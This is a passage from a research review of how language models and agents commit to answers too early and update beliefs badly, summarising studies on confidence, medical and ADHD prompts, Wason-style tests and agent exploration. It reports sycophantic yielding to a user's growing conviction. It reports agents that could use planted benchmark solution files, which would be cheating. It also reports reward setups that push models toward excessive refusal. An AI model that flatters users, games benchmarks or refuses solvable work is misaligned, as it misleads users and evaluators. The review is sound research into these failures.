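Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when the answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. With contrary advice, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer, but the averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden ones through chance variation alone. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 0.21, although the answer gave it no new information about the city.

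Kumaran and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. To check that the model was not just copying, they asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one. It corrected the answer in 74.5% of cases. In another experiment, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model. The effect of seeing the answer disappeared, with changes in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Ordinary anchoring on the first answer should have persisted regardless of its source, so the effect depended on the model taking the answer to be its own.

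*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers in the latitude task.

The same experiment revealed an error in the opposite direction. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

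0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should keep the answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma instead switched more often than not unless its initial confidence had been above about 0.96. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, as the prompt explained, and deserves no weight at all. Yet Gemma usually followed even this adviser when its own confidence had been below 0.77.

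On average, contrary advice moved the model's confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Agreeing advice moved it only 1.1 times as far, which is close to correct. This counts against both confirmation bias and a general eagerness to please, since either would give agreeing advice too much weight.

When the first answer was visible and the advice contradicted it, the two errors partly cancelled, so a test that used only visible answers would have made the model look almost rational. The model's average confidence ended only 0.09 above the Bayesian figure, compared with 0.30 below it when the answer was hidden.

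Kumaran (2026) found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's output probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, while the confidence it states in words reflects its readiness to commit. The latitude experiments used output probabilities and the biology study used stated confidence, so some of the overreaction in biology may be a change in the models' readiness to commit.

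### Stick or switch

Patients often make suggestions ("could it be lupus?") that, unlike advice with a stated accuracy, are not evidence. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested how 17 models handle such suggestions by spreading the options of a medical exam question over several turns. In their design, called Stick-or-Switch, the model first chooses between two options. Each later turn offers one new option and asks the model to stick to its answer or switch.

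The design measures three things. Positive conviction is the share of questions on which the model picks the right answer at the start and keeps it against every wrong option. For negative conviction, Guo and colleagues remove the right answer, so the model should choose "none of the above" and keep it. Flexibility is tested after a model has correctly chosen "none of the above" on the first turn. The second turn offers either the right answer, which the model should accept, or another wrong one. The table gives results for MedQA questions.

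| Model | Accuracy, all options at once | Right answer kept | "None of the above" kept | Wrong suggestion accepted | Right suggestion accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 69.5% | 4.2% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% | 41.0% | 15.4% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.6% | 56.3% | 32.7% | 38.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 49.2% | 47.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 57.4% | 41.0% | 25.0% | 36.3% | 65.7% |

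Most models lost accuracy when the options came one at a time. A small chance of error at each turn adds up, as it did with early answers in MedEVM, so part of this loss needs no social explanation.

On average, the models that Guo and colleagues tested accepted right suggestions 29 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The researchers describe many models as switching blindly, accepting both at nearly the same rate, which fits the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a few very small models. The three Qwen3 models seem to have chosen at random, perhaps because of the answer format, so they may not have been yielding to suggestions at all. Whatever their size, they scored about 6% on MedQA and about 13% on the other two sets of questions. Tossing a coin at every turn would give similar scores, with the right answer kept 6.25% of the time after four turns and 12.5%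 after three.

The stronger models had the most trouble with "none of the above". GPT-5.2 kept a right answer on 89.8% of MedQA questions but kept "none of the above" on only 69.5%. On a harder set of published clinical cases, GPT-5.2 accepted 20.1% of wrong suggestions after first rejecting another wrong option, and GPT-4o accepted 53.0%. A model without a diagnosis has nothing to compare the new suggestion with, so it must judge whether the suggestion is good enough by itself. The question may also seem to call for an answer. The size of the loss is unclear because the baseline Guo and colleagues give for this test repeats the accuracy figures from the first test.

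### A user who grows more certain

Stick-or-Switch uses neutral wording, whereas real users often argue for a diagnosis they already believe. In *When conviction outpaces evidence*, Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 fictional accounts of adults who wonder whether they have ADHD. Later information made ADHD more plausible in eight accounts, remained insufficient in another eight, and pointed to something else, such as lack of sleep or anxiety, in the remaining eight.

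Each account had two versions, which began with the same message and continued over four more turns. In the evidence version, the user added clinical facts, such as whether the problem went back to childhood or also occurred outside work. In the conviction version, the user reported a positive online screening test, recognised themselves in posts about ADHD, became increasingly sure, and finally asked the model to confirm the diagnosis without a formal assessment. A positive screen justifies a formal assessment but little more, since only about 12% to 22% of people who screen positive in primary care have ADHD.

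Qin and colleagues tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5 Instant), Gemini 3.6 Flash and ByteDance's Doubao in the summer of 2026, and collected 1,440 responses. Two trained raters looked for what the study calls diagnostic boundary failures, which are responses that express more certainty than the information supports. (The term is unrelated to the sufficiency boundary in MedEVM.)

| Boundary failures | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
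|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical evidence grows | 9.0% | 8.3% | 9.0% | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| Only the user's conviction grows | 9.7% | 13.9% | 20.1% | 29.2% | 38.2% |

The rate had tripled by turn 4, before the user asked for confirmation. Over all five turns of the conviction version, it was 15.0% for ChatGPT, 20.8% for Gemini and 30.8% for Doubao.

The same models handled clinical evidence fairly well. On a scale from 0 (ADHD unlikely) to 4 (ADHD established), their median rating rose from 2 to 3 when the facts supported ADHD, stayed at 1 when they remained insufficient, and fell from 2 to 0 when they supported another explanation. But in the accounts with insufficient evidence, the median rose from 1 to 3 when the user's conviction grew, even though there were hardly any new clinical facts.

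Growing conviction may not be the only cause. By turn 5, the conviction prompts averaged 106 words and mentioned ADHD six times, compared with 67 words and one mention in the evidence prompts. Repeating the name of a disorder might push a model towards that diagnosis, no matter who repeats it. The raters could also tell from the responses which version they were reading. Their judgments of the last turn are hard to reconcile, because they found that about 83% of responses handled the request for confirmation appropriately but counted 38% as boundary failures.

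The study also doesn't show that users can gradually persuade a model over the course of a conversation, because each turn took place in a new chat that contained the user's messages so far and none of the model's replies. Leaving out the earlier answers probably made the models easier to persuade, judging by the latitude experiments.

### Separating evidence from pressure

The same model can resist changing its answer in one situation and change it too readily in another, and Gemma 3 12B is the clearest example. It held on to a visible answer that it took to be its own, but it overreacted when an adviser disagreed. The adviser gave evidence and disagreement in the same message, so the experiment cannot show which of them Gemma overweighted. *BeliefScope* (2026) raises the same objection to earlier work in general and argues that researchers should vary evidence and pressure independently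 while keeping the claim fixed.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) separates the influences on a model's response by matching each to a different answer. It starts with questions that the model answers correctly by itself. The user then asserts a second answer without support, while a passage in the prompt supports a third. A model that keeps its original answer counts as stubborn, one that adopts the user's answer as sycophantic, and one that adopts the passage's answer as having updated. The label "stubborn" is somewhat unfair because the passage is deliberately false, so a model that trusts its own knowledge is making a mistake only if its task is to follow the passage.

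*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tests models with genuine evidence and varies who provides it. In one condition, the user merely says they think a wrong answer is right and asks whether the model is sure. In another, the model receives a reference note, and in a third, the user presents the note's content as their own view. A good model should ignore the first message and respond equally to the other two. According to the paper's title, training a model to resist users can also make it less responsive to evidence.

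That side effect would make sense if models used the same process for both. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that deferring to a user is one case of how models generally revise answers when new information enters the prompt. In its experiments, models sided more often with a source that looked reliable than with a user who contradicted it. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar argument about moral questions. The eight models it tested moved towards views near their own but not towards distant ones, and gave identical content different weight depending on its source.

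Kumaran and colleagues argue for two separate mechanisms, but the accounts are compatible. Models may process evidence and pressure in much the same way, and the boost from seeing their own answer may be separate. This would also explain why models showed little sign of defending an earlier position in the biology and ADHD studies, where they had new material to respond to. A stronger test would combine the two kinds of experiment by presenting the same finding as either a laboratory report or the user's opinion, and showing the model its earlier diagnosis in half of the runs of each kind.

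## Agents that run experiments and investigate faults

An agent that investigates a scientific question or a software fault produces much of its own evidence. If it settles on a wrong explanation early, that explanation also affects which experiments it runs next, and the results may continue to fit the explanation.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason studied this problem with a simple task. He told people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 obeyed a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. He told them only whether each triple obeyed the rule, and they could guess the rule at any time.

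The hidden rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Suppose someone guesses a much narrower rule, "even numbers that go up by two". The table shows the answer each rule predicts for four possible tests.

| Test | Guess: even numbers that go up by two | Hidden rule: increasing numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | yes | yes |
| 20-22-24 | yes | yes |
| 1-2-3 | no | yes |
| 6-4-2 | no | no |

The first two tests fit both the guess (even numbers that go up by two) and the actual rule (numbers in increasing order). Both predict a yes, so by Bayes' rule, a yes leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. The same is true of every other triple that fits the guess, because it will also be in increasing order. Someone who proposes only such triples will hear yes every time and never learn that the guess is too narrow. Testing 1-2-3 reveals the mistake, because the guess predicts a no but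 the answer is yes. Some triples that break the guess, such as 6-4-2, don't help distinguish the rules, because both predict a no.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts Wason's results. Of 29 participants, 6 announced the correct rule on their first attempt and 21 eventually found it. Those who were right the first time had proposed an average of 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it. Among those whose first announcement was wrong, the ratio was 0.24.

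Tests that fit the guess can be useful because they can refute a guess that is too broad, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. If the two rules in the table were swapped, so that the guess was "increasing numbers", the test 1-2-3 would fit the guess and get a no. Someone who doesn't know whether a guess is too narrow or too broad needs both kinds of test.

### Language models on the same task

Jhaveri and colleagues turned the task into a game for eight language models. Three of the models played with reasoning mode both on and off, making eleven set-ups, each of which played 80 games. The opening triple always satisfied the hidden rule and three others. On each of 45 turns, the model guessed the rule, proposed a triple, and was told whether the triple satisfied the hidden rule. A separate language model translated each guess into a short program that checked whether the next triple fitted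 the guess.

In all eleven set-ups, most of the tests (58% to 88%) fitted the model's guess. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the most successful. GPT-4o found it in 9 of its 80 games, each time with its first guess, before it had run any tests. In the other 71 games, it ran 45 tests without finding the rule.

One sample game starts from 12, −36, −36, and the hidden rule is that all the numbers are even. The model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It tests 2-4-4 and 4-6-6, gets a yes both times and keeps its guess. Testing 2-4-6 would have exposed the error, but so would 3-5-5, which fits the guess and would have got a no. The model's tests missed the error partly because they fitted the guess and partly because every number in them was even. Some of the hidden rules are quite narrow, such as "all cube numbers", so a test that fits a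 wrong guess could often have refuted it. The ratio is therefore only a rough measure of how well a model tests its ideas.

Set-ups with higher ratios found the rule more often, both with and without reasoning. Some of this correlation may arise because more capable models do better on both measures. The pattern is weaker within a single set-up. Ten of the eleven set-ups allow a comparison between the tests before a correct guess and those in games the model never solved. The ratio was higher in the solved games for six set-ups and lower for four, all of which used the two smaller Qwen3 models. Reasoning mode also raised success while lowering the ratio. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games instead of 33%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Experiments provide better evidence that testing style matters, since prompts that pushed reasoning models to look for counterexamples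 raised both the ratio and the success rate.

The format may have added to the bias. The model had to state a guess before its first test and after every result, and the program deleted the model's reasoning from the record. In later turns, the model could therefore see its earlier guesses but not the alternatives it had considered. In the latitude experiments, Gemma 3 12B stuck to its answer much more when that answer was visible to it.

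Jhaveri and colleagues found a similar but milder tendency in a second game, in which the model places objects on a machine to work out which of them switch it on. The ratio in this game ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Qwen3-32B without reasoning had the highest ratio, meaning half of its tests went against its guess, and it solved 64% of the games. With reasoning on, its ratio was 0.54 and it solved 57%.

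### Choosing between two peers

An agent can also stop learning by using only the option it currently prefers. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent pass arithmetic questions to one of two peers. Peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%, but the agent did not know this. Before each of 50 rounds, it saw how often it had chosen each peer and how well each had done. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 runs.

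All three models tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, and sometimes that peer was B. The agent therefore tended to choose A either in nearly every round of a run or in hardly any. A sensible agent would try both peers for a while and then increasingly favour A.

Suppose an agent tries each peer once and from then on always chooses the one with the better success rate. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A gets its first question wrong and B gets its first one right. A's success rate is then zero, and B's can never fall to zero because it has one success on record, so the agent will never return to A, even if B gets the next ten questions wrong. This rule locks the agent in to the worse peer in at least 20% of runs because the agent stops collecting evidence about A, even though it never misreads a result. Choi and colleagues prove a related result for a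 constructed case, in which an agent that always picks the option with the best average so far keeps losing at a steady rate however long it plays.

A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) served as a comparison. It adds a bonus to each peer's success rate that is larger for peers with fewer trials, so it eventually tries a neglected peer again. Its runs clustered around choosing A most of the time.

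Lock-in did little harm in this experiment. An agent that always chose B would expect 25 correct answers in 50 rounds instead of 30. The difference between the peers is also hard to detect. Even after 25 trials of each, A would be ahead only about 70% of the time, so some runs should end up favouring the wrong peer. But the agents settled after the first few rounds, when the record gave almost no evidence of which peer was better.

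### Plans to explore

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models planned with what they achieved, and found that lock-in does not necessarily mean an agent isn't trying to explore, although it looks that way. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments from seven datasets in five areas of chemistry and biology. One dataset contained 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a chemical reaction. The model could test 50 of them, five at a time, and a program looked up the real result of each.

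In Akke and colleagues' study, the models' written reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases. A language model scored how strongly each piece of reasoning aimed to explore, and the researchers compared these scores with the novelty, rarity and coverage of the experiments the tested models then chose. The correlation was about zero for novelty and rarity and only weakly positive for coverage.

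Akke and colleagues argue that the models act on what they write, since their choices matched the beliefs in their reasoning fairly closely (correlation 0.76). But when the models picked an experiment in order to explore, it was usually a small variation on one already listed in the prompt. Akke and colleagues call this context-stickiness and describe it as a gap in ability. Explicitly telling the models to explore changed none of the study's measures. When the list of past results was removed and the model was left with a statistical tool that had learned from them, the intention to explore predicted actual exploration much better, although the effect on the quality of the final results was mixed. Prompting also did little in the larger experiments of Choi and colleagues, where agents told to balance trying new peers against using good ones often did worse than agents that chose peers at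 random.

Belief entrenchment did not cause the narrow search. Akke and colleagues applied the Martingale Score and found that the models overreacted to new results, as in the biology study by Igoe and colleagues. The overreaction remained after they corrected for measurement noise, which makes even a rational agent appear to overreact. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as after later ones. A model can therefore change its beliefs readily and still test only a narrow range of possibilities, so a list of its experiments alone could wrongly suggest that it is committed to one hypothesis.

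### Solutions found and left unused

Running the right test helps only if the agent uses the result. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting complete solutions where agents would come across them. They used three existing benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (tasks on a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Verified (bugs in real software) and AppWorld (everyday jobs such as managing emails and calendars). The table gives the range across three models (gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A) and the success rate of gpt-oss-120b with and without the planted solutions.

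| Benchmark | Runs that found the solution | Runs that used it | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

The benchmarks differed in what counted as finding the solution. In the first two, it could mean only that the agent saw a file called solution.sh in a list of files, which it might reasonably not open. In AppWorld, the agent saw help text describing a command that returned the complete solution to its task. gpt-oss-120b saw this text in 97.5% of its runs and used the command in 0.5%.

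Some of the other results make it unlikely that the agents left the solutions alone only because using them would be cheating. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it found at its lowest reasoning setting and 46% at its highest. On SWE-Bench, agents with only a basic command line used the solutions about twice as often as agents that also had a file-editing tool, and there is no obvious reason why an editing tool would make agents more reluctant to cheat. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with a familiar tool go straight into the routine they have learned for it.

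Training on one kind of task seems to strengthen such routines. A model trained on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2% of them at the first attempt, while a model trained on more varied command-line tasks solved 34.5%. However, the AppWorld-trained model used the planted solution in only 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the other model. This resembles premature commitment because an unexpected and highly relevant observation usually did not change what the agents did next, although they had settled on a way of working rather than on a hypothesis.

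### Reading the records of scientific agents

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for ignored evidence on a much larger scale, running agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. In some domains, such as molecular simulation, the agent mainly had to carry out a known procedure correctly. In others, it had to work out something hidden, for example by choosing chemical tests to identify the ions in a limited sample of solution.

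Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the records of these runs in two stages. It first marked each step as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction, judging a result, updating a belief or committing to a hypothesis. It then linked the steps that depended on each other. Ríos-García and colleagues searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. One was a loop, in which a hypothesis leads to a test, then to an update and then to a new hypothesis. Another was ignored evidence, which appears as a result with no link to any later step.

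| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It gathered evidence and ignored it | 68% |
| It formed a hypothesis from evidence | 65% |
| It stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| It brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 26% is a share of all runs, including those in which no result contradicted the agent's hypothesis and it had no reason to revise it. The 68% is also hard to interpret alone, because a long run can contain one ignored result among many that the agent used. Ignored evidence was most common in the procedural domains (82%), where many results may be routine messages that need no response. It was less common in domains where the agent had to test hypotheses (60%), but that is still high for tasks that depend on evidence, and 63% of runs in those domains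 contained an untested hypothesis.

Ríos-García and colleagues also had agents continue from a partial record of an earlier successful run. The first one or two steps were enough to improve results in the procedural domains, but in the hypothesis-driven domains the record helped only when it included all but the last one or two steps. Agents that started with good evidence therefore still had trouble drawing the right conclusion from it.

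The study tested GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and two models from 2025, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Current models are much stronger, so the percentages may be out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled all the runs, including its own. The labels capture only what an agent wrote down, so an agent that took a result into account without mentioning it would look the same as one that ignored it. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold accounted for 1.5%.

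### Withdrawing or reversing the data

A more direct test of whether an agent uses its data is to change the data and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the right answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different option, for example by moving a gene's activity from one type of cell to another. They confirmed each change with a statistic chosen in advance. In a third version, they only shuffled and renamed parts of the data. Agents gave the same answer on this version as on the original 98% of the time, the same rate as when they ran again on the original data.

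Changing the data avoids having to interpret an agent's written record. Two agents could write identical analyses of the original data but respond differently if the data changed, so reading a single run cannot show whether the answer depended on the data. Zhang and Li call an answer evidence-grounded if it is right on the original data, follows the reversed data, and, when they withdraw the evidence, either changes or comes with a statement that the data cannot settle the question. They also tested much newer models than Ríos-García's team did.

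| Model | Right with the data | Right without any data | Followed reversed data | Right and evidence-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

On average, 95% of the three Claude models' answers were right, but only 41% were both right and grounded in the evidence. When the evidence pointed to another option, 61% of the Claude runs chose that option and 30% kept the original answer. When the evidence was missing, 35% of the runs reported that the data could not settle the question, but 84% of those runs still gave the original answer. One question asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line the blood vessels. The original answer was PECAM1, but Zhang and Li had deleted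 that gene from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and still chose it because it was "the only option left".

Keeping the old answer can be rational. An agent that knows from many published studies that a gene marks a cell type might start with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of that answer. If a new dataset is ten times as probable under a different answer, the odds should only fall to about 10 to 1. But the questions were about the supplied data, and most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned any conflict. Agents were also only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cells (67%).

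In a further experiment, Zhang and Li replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code in ten of the questions. Without the data, the agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, which is close to guessing. With the data, it barely changed, so the agents could still do the analysis. They followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names. This suggests that in many of the original runs, the agent probably had its answer before it opened the data, much as Med42-v2-70B picked a diagnosis before reading any facts about the patient. Removing the names also removes other clues to meaning, so competition from prior knowledge may not be the only reason for the change.

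With only 18 questions, the differences between the models could easily be due to chance. The multiple-choice format explains some of the failures with missing data, because agents could rule out the other options or had to pick one. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", agents gave the original answer less than half as often when data were missing. The option did not help with reversed data, because those data do support an answer.

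Language models also graded the runs, using the original answer key. They usually gave a run that ignored the reversed data a higher score than one that followed it. A grader given the expected answer can therefore score a failure to use evidence as good analysis.

### Faults in cloud systems

Software engineers face a version of the diagnostic problem called root cause analysis. A cloud service consists of many programs that depend on one another, and a fault in one can set off alerts in several others, often far from where it began. An engineer who blames the first program to raise an alert may spend hours investigating a symptom instead of the cause.

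In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested six open models, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, on 300 faults in two test systems. Each model read the alerts and ranked the three most likely causes. In the agent versions, it could also use tools to look up components and trace the connections between them. The most accurate model, Qwen3-32B, included the right component and fault type among its three causes in at most 36% of cases on the smaller system and 9% on the larger one, compared with 6% and 0.4% for random guessing.

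Riddell and colleagues read 170 records of the models' work and identified 16 kinds of reasoning failure. GPT-5 then searched 3,073 records for them. Two of the researchers independently checked 30 of the records and agreed closely. The average record contained about five failures, such as invented alerts, causes that came after their supposed effects, and claims that the model kept after a tool had contradicted them.

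They define anchoring as fixing on one hypothesis early and neglecting the alternatives. This is closer to premature commitment than to anchoring in the usual clinical sense, since it doesn't require the first piece of information to have had too much weight. The grader looked for a model that considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives before naming a definite cause, or that planned to check several components and then checked only one. It applied the label only where the model had an opportunity to explore, and scored the severity from 3 to 5:

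| Score | What the grader had to see |
|---|---|
| 3 | Some variety in the planned checks, and the model carried out some of them |
| 4 | Some variety in the planned checks, but the model carried out none of them |
| 5 | Anchoring dominated the analysis and affected every hypothesis |

Counting alternatives makes the label easier to apply consistently but ignores how strong the evidence was. If one alert establishes the cause, a model does not need to consider others. The requirement to name three causes also complicates the count, because a model that has settled on one may add two more just to complete the answer. The list of faults has a separate entry for failing to revise a contradicted claim, which helps distinguish models that never looked for alternatives from models that found contrary evidence and disregarded it.

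Anchoring was more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen models, particularly when they worked through several steps. The most common group of failures, though, was weakly supported claims about individual causes, such as those based on invented or insufficient evidence. So these models often had trouble supporting even their preferred explanation, whether or not they considered others.

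Anchoring was, however, among the failures most strongly associated with wrong answers. When it was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. Repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update had similar associations. The grader could see the true cause while judging the reasoning, although it was instructed to treat it only as context. It may therefore have judged an early focus on one component to be anchoring when that component was not the cause, and efficient work when it was. Difficult faults could also produce the association, because alerts that nearly all point to the wrong component encourage both an early fixed hypothesis and a wrong answer.

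## Why models settle early

Researchers have proposed four causes of premature commitment. Training may reward models for giving an answer, and placing the question before the evidence may prompt one. A model's own earlier replies may make it keep its first guess. The model may also not know which findings distinguish similar hypotheses. These causes can operate together, since a model's earlier replies can explain why it keeps its first answer but not why it gave that answer too soon.

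### Rewards for answering

If training gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a refusal, a model loses nothing by guessing. Suppose training also gives a point for refusing a task that lacks necessary information. Let u be the probability that the task is unsolvable, and p the probability of answering correctly if it is solvable. Then

expected reward for refusing = u

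expected reward for answering = (1 − u) × p

When every training task is solvable, u is zero and even a wild guess is better than refusing. When a tenth are unsolvable and the model can't tell which, refusing is better only if p, the chance of solving a solvable task, is below about 0.11. When half are unsolvable, refusing is better unless the model is certain of solving the solvable ones.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with rewards of this kind in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*. Their training conversations revealed maths and coding tasks in pieces, and some ended before the model had everything it needed to solve the task. The table shows how the share of these unsolvable conversations affected the trained model. The last column is its accuracy in conversation as a percentage of its accuracy when it got all the pieces in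 one message.

| Unsolvable share in training | Unsolvable tasks it declined | Accuracy kept in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 23.0% | 58.8% |
| 0% | 17.4% | 64.3% |
| 10% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| 30% | 72.8% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 92.8% | 27.4% |

Rewarding only accuracy made the model slightly less willing to decline, though a drop of 5.6 points in one small model could be chance. The effect of rewarding refusals is much too large to be chance. The collapse at 50% is roughly what one would calculate for a model that can't tell the two kinds of task apart. Li, Chen and colleagues instead argue that it happens because refusing is easier to learn than solving.

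Rewards can change how readily a model answers, but this does not establish that they caused commercial models to answer early. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) comes closest to testing this by comparing how often four models refused unanswerable questions before and after reinforcement learning. However, it presents each question in a single message, so it does not measure how early a model answers while gathering evidence.

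*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), which tested models that read images, found that 62% of first answers came in the first two fifths of the evidence. It attributes these early answers both to ordinary training that rewards a helpful answer on every turn and to its own prompt, which required either an answer or a clarifying question each time. It leaves the causal test, forcing an answer at a fixed turn, to future work, so the training explanation is still a conjecture for the models people use every day.

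Huang and colleagues tried rejecting models' premature answers to logic problems with three missing facts. The models then asked more questions than the required minimum, and their results improved. They could keep asking questions but did not do so unprompted, which also fits the explanation that training made answering the default.

### A question that comes before the evidence

If seeing the question early causes models to answer early, withholding it until the end should help, and in MINT it did. But withholding the question both prevents a model from using it to guide its reading and removes the chance to answer early. Showing the question first but accepting no answer until the end would better separate these effects.

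The final answers suggest that the opportunity to answer matters more than knowing the question. Like GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-20B recovered from its early answers on MedQA. It finished with 88.8% correct when Fang and colleagues showed it the question first and 86.0% when they showed it last, so knowing the question from the start evidently did not impair how it interpreted the evidence.

An early question also affects some models more than others. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely answered from the question alone (in 5.9% and 3.7% of cases), unlike Med42-v2-70B. The prompt was the same, so the difference must come from the models, probably from their training.

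### The model's own earlier text

A model's input includes its earlier replies as well as the user's messages. If those replies make it stick with a wrong guess, removing them but keeping the evidence should improve its final answer.

*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how Qwen3-8B's earlier replies affect its final answer when a task is split across messages. The researchers replaced each earlier reply with a neutral acknowledgement of the same length and left the user's messages unchanged. This moved the model's word-by-word predictions for the final answer closer to those it made when the whole task came in one message. Hiding only the parts of its replies that committed to an answer also helped, mainly when that answer was wrong.

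In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that removing a model's earlier replies recovered part of the accuracy lost on maths problems. They also studied real conversations, where a language model judged that 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies had carried over an error or unwanted content from earlier ones. In one example, a user asked for a different method of plotting data, and the new code kept a setting that only suited the old method. The three most common kinds of carry-over accounted for 96 cases, and all 96 disappeared when the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length.

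This rules out length alone as the cause, but the 96 out of 96 result is less impressive than it sounds, because an error can't carry over from a reply that is no longer there, and some of the cases would probably have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had simply answered again. In one of the new replies, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" as if it had written the text itself. That fits the latitude experiments, in which Gemma 3 12B defended an answer only when it took the answer to be its own.

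Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, put the share of such errors much higher. They collected wrong final answers to tasks that models usually solved in one message, and GPT-4o traced 70% to 90% of them to earlier replies. The final reply also resembled the previous one about as closely in successful conversations as in failed ones, and they take this as evidence that models follow good and bad replies alike. However, they sorted the conversations by whether the final answer was right, not by whether the earlier reply was. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) tests the idea more directly. It gave agents at the same point in a maze different records of earlier moves, and they imitated bad moves as well as good ones. After a bad start, their score was 3.1 or 32.8, depending on how the scaffold trimmed the record.

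Training experiments give a rough idea of how much each cause contributes. In *Found in Conversation*, Llama-3.1-8B solved 71.5% of maths problems when all the details came in one message and 44.7% when they came over several. Training it mainly to wait for missing details raised its multi-message accuracy to 55.6%, closing about 40% of the gap. That training also taught it to answer the completed problems and left it waiting too often, so the 40% doesn't cleanly measure the effect of learning to wait. Lin and colleagues trained only the final answer, not the decision to wait. Qwen3-8B's multi-message accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.5%, while its single-message accuracy stayed at 90.2%. Much of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from how a model uses its early replies after all the evidence has arrived.

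Some results limit this explanation. The stronger models in MINT saw their early answers and still corrected most of the wrong ones. In MedEVM, a record of earlier decisions to wait made models more likely to wait again, so a model's own text can also delay an answer.

### Not recognising the decisive finding

A model that does not know how two diseases differ might take any typical symptom of one as confirmation. It should also still confuse them after the decisive finding arrives. In MedEVM, models usually ranked the right diagnosis first once they had that finding, so missing knowledge can explain only some of the errors.

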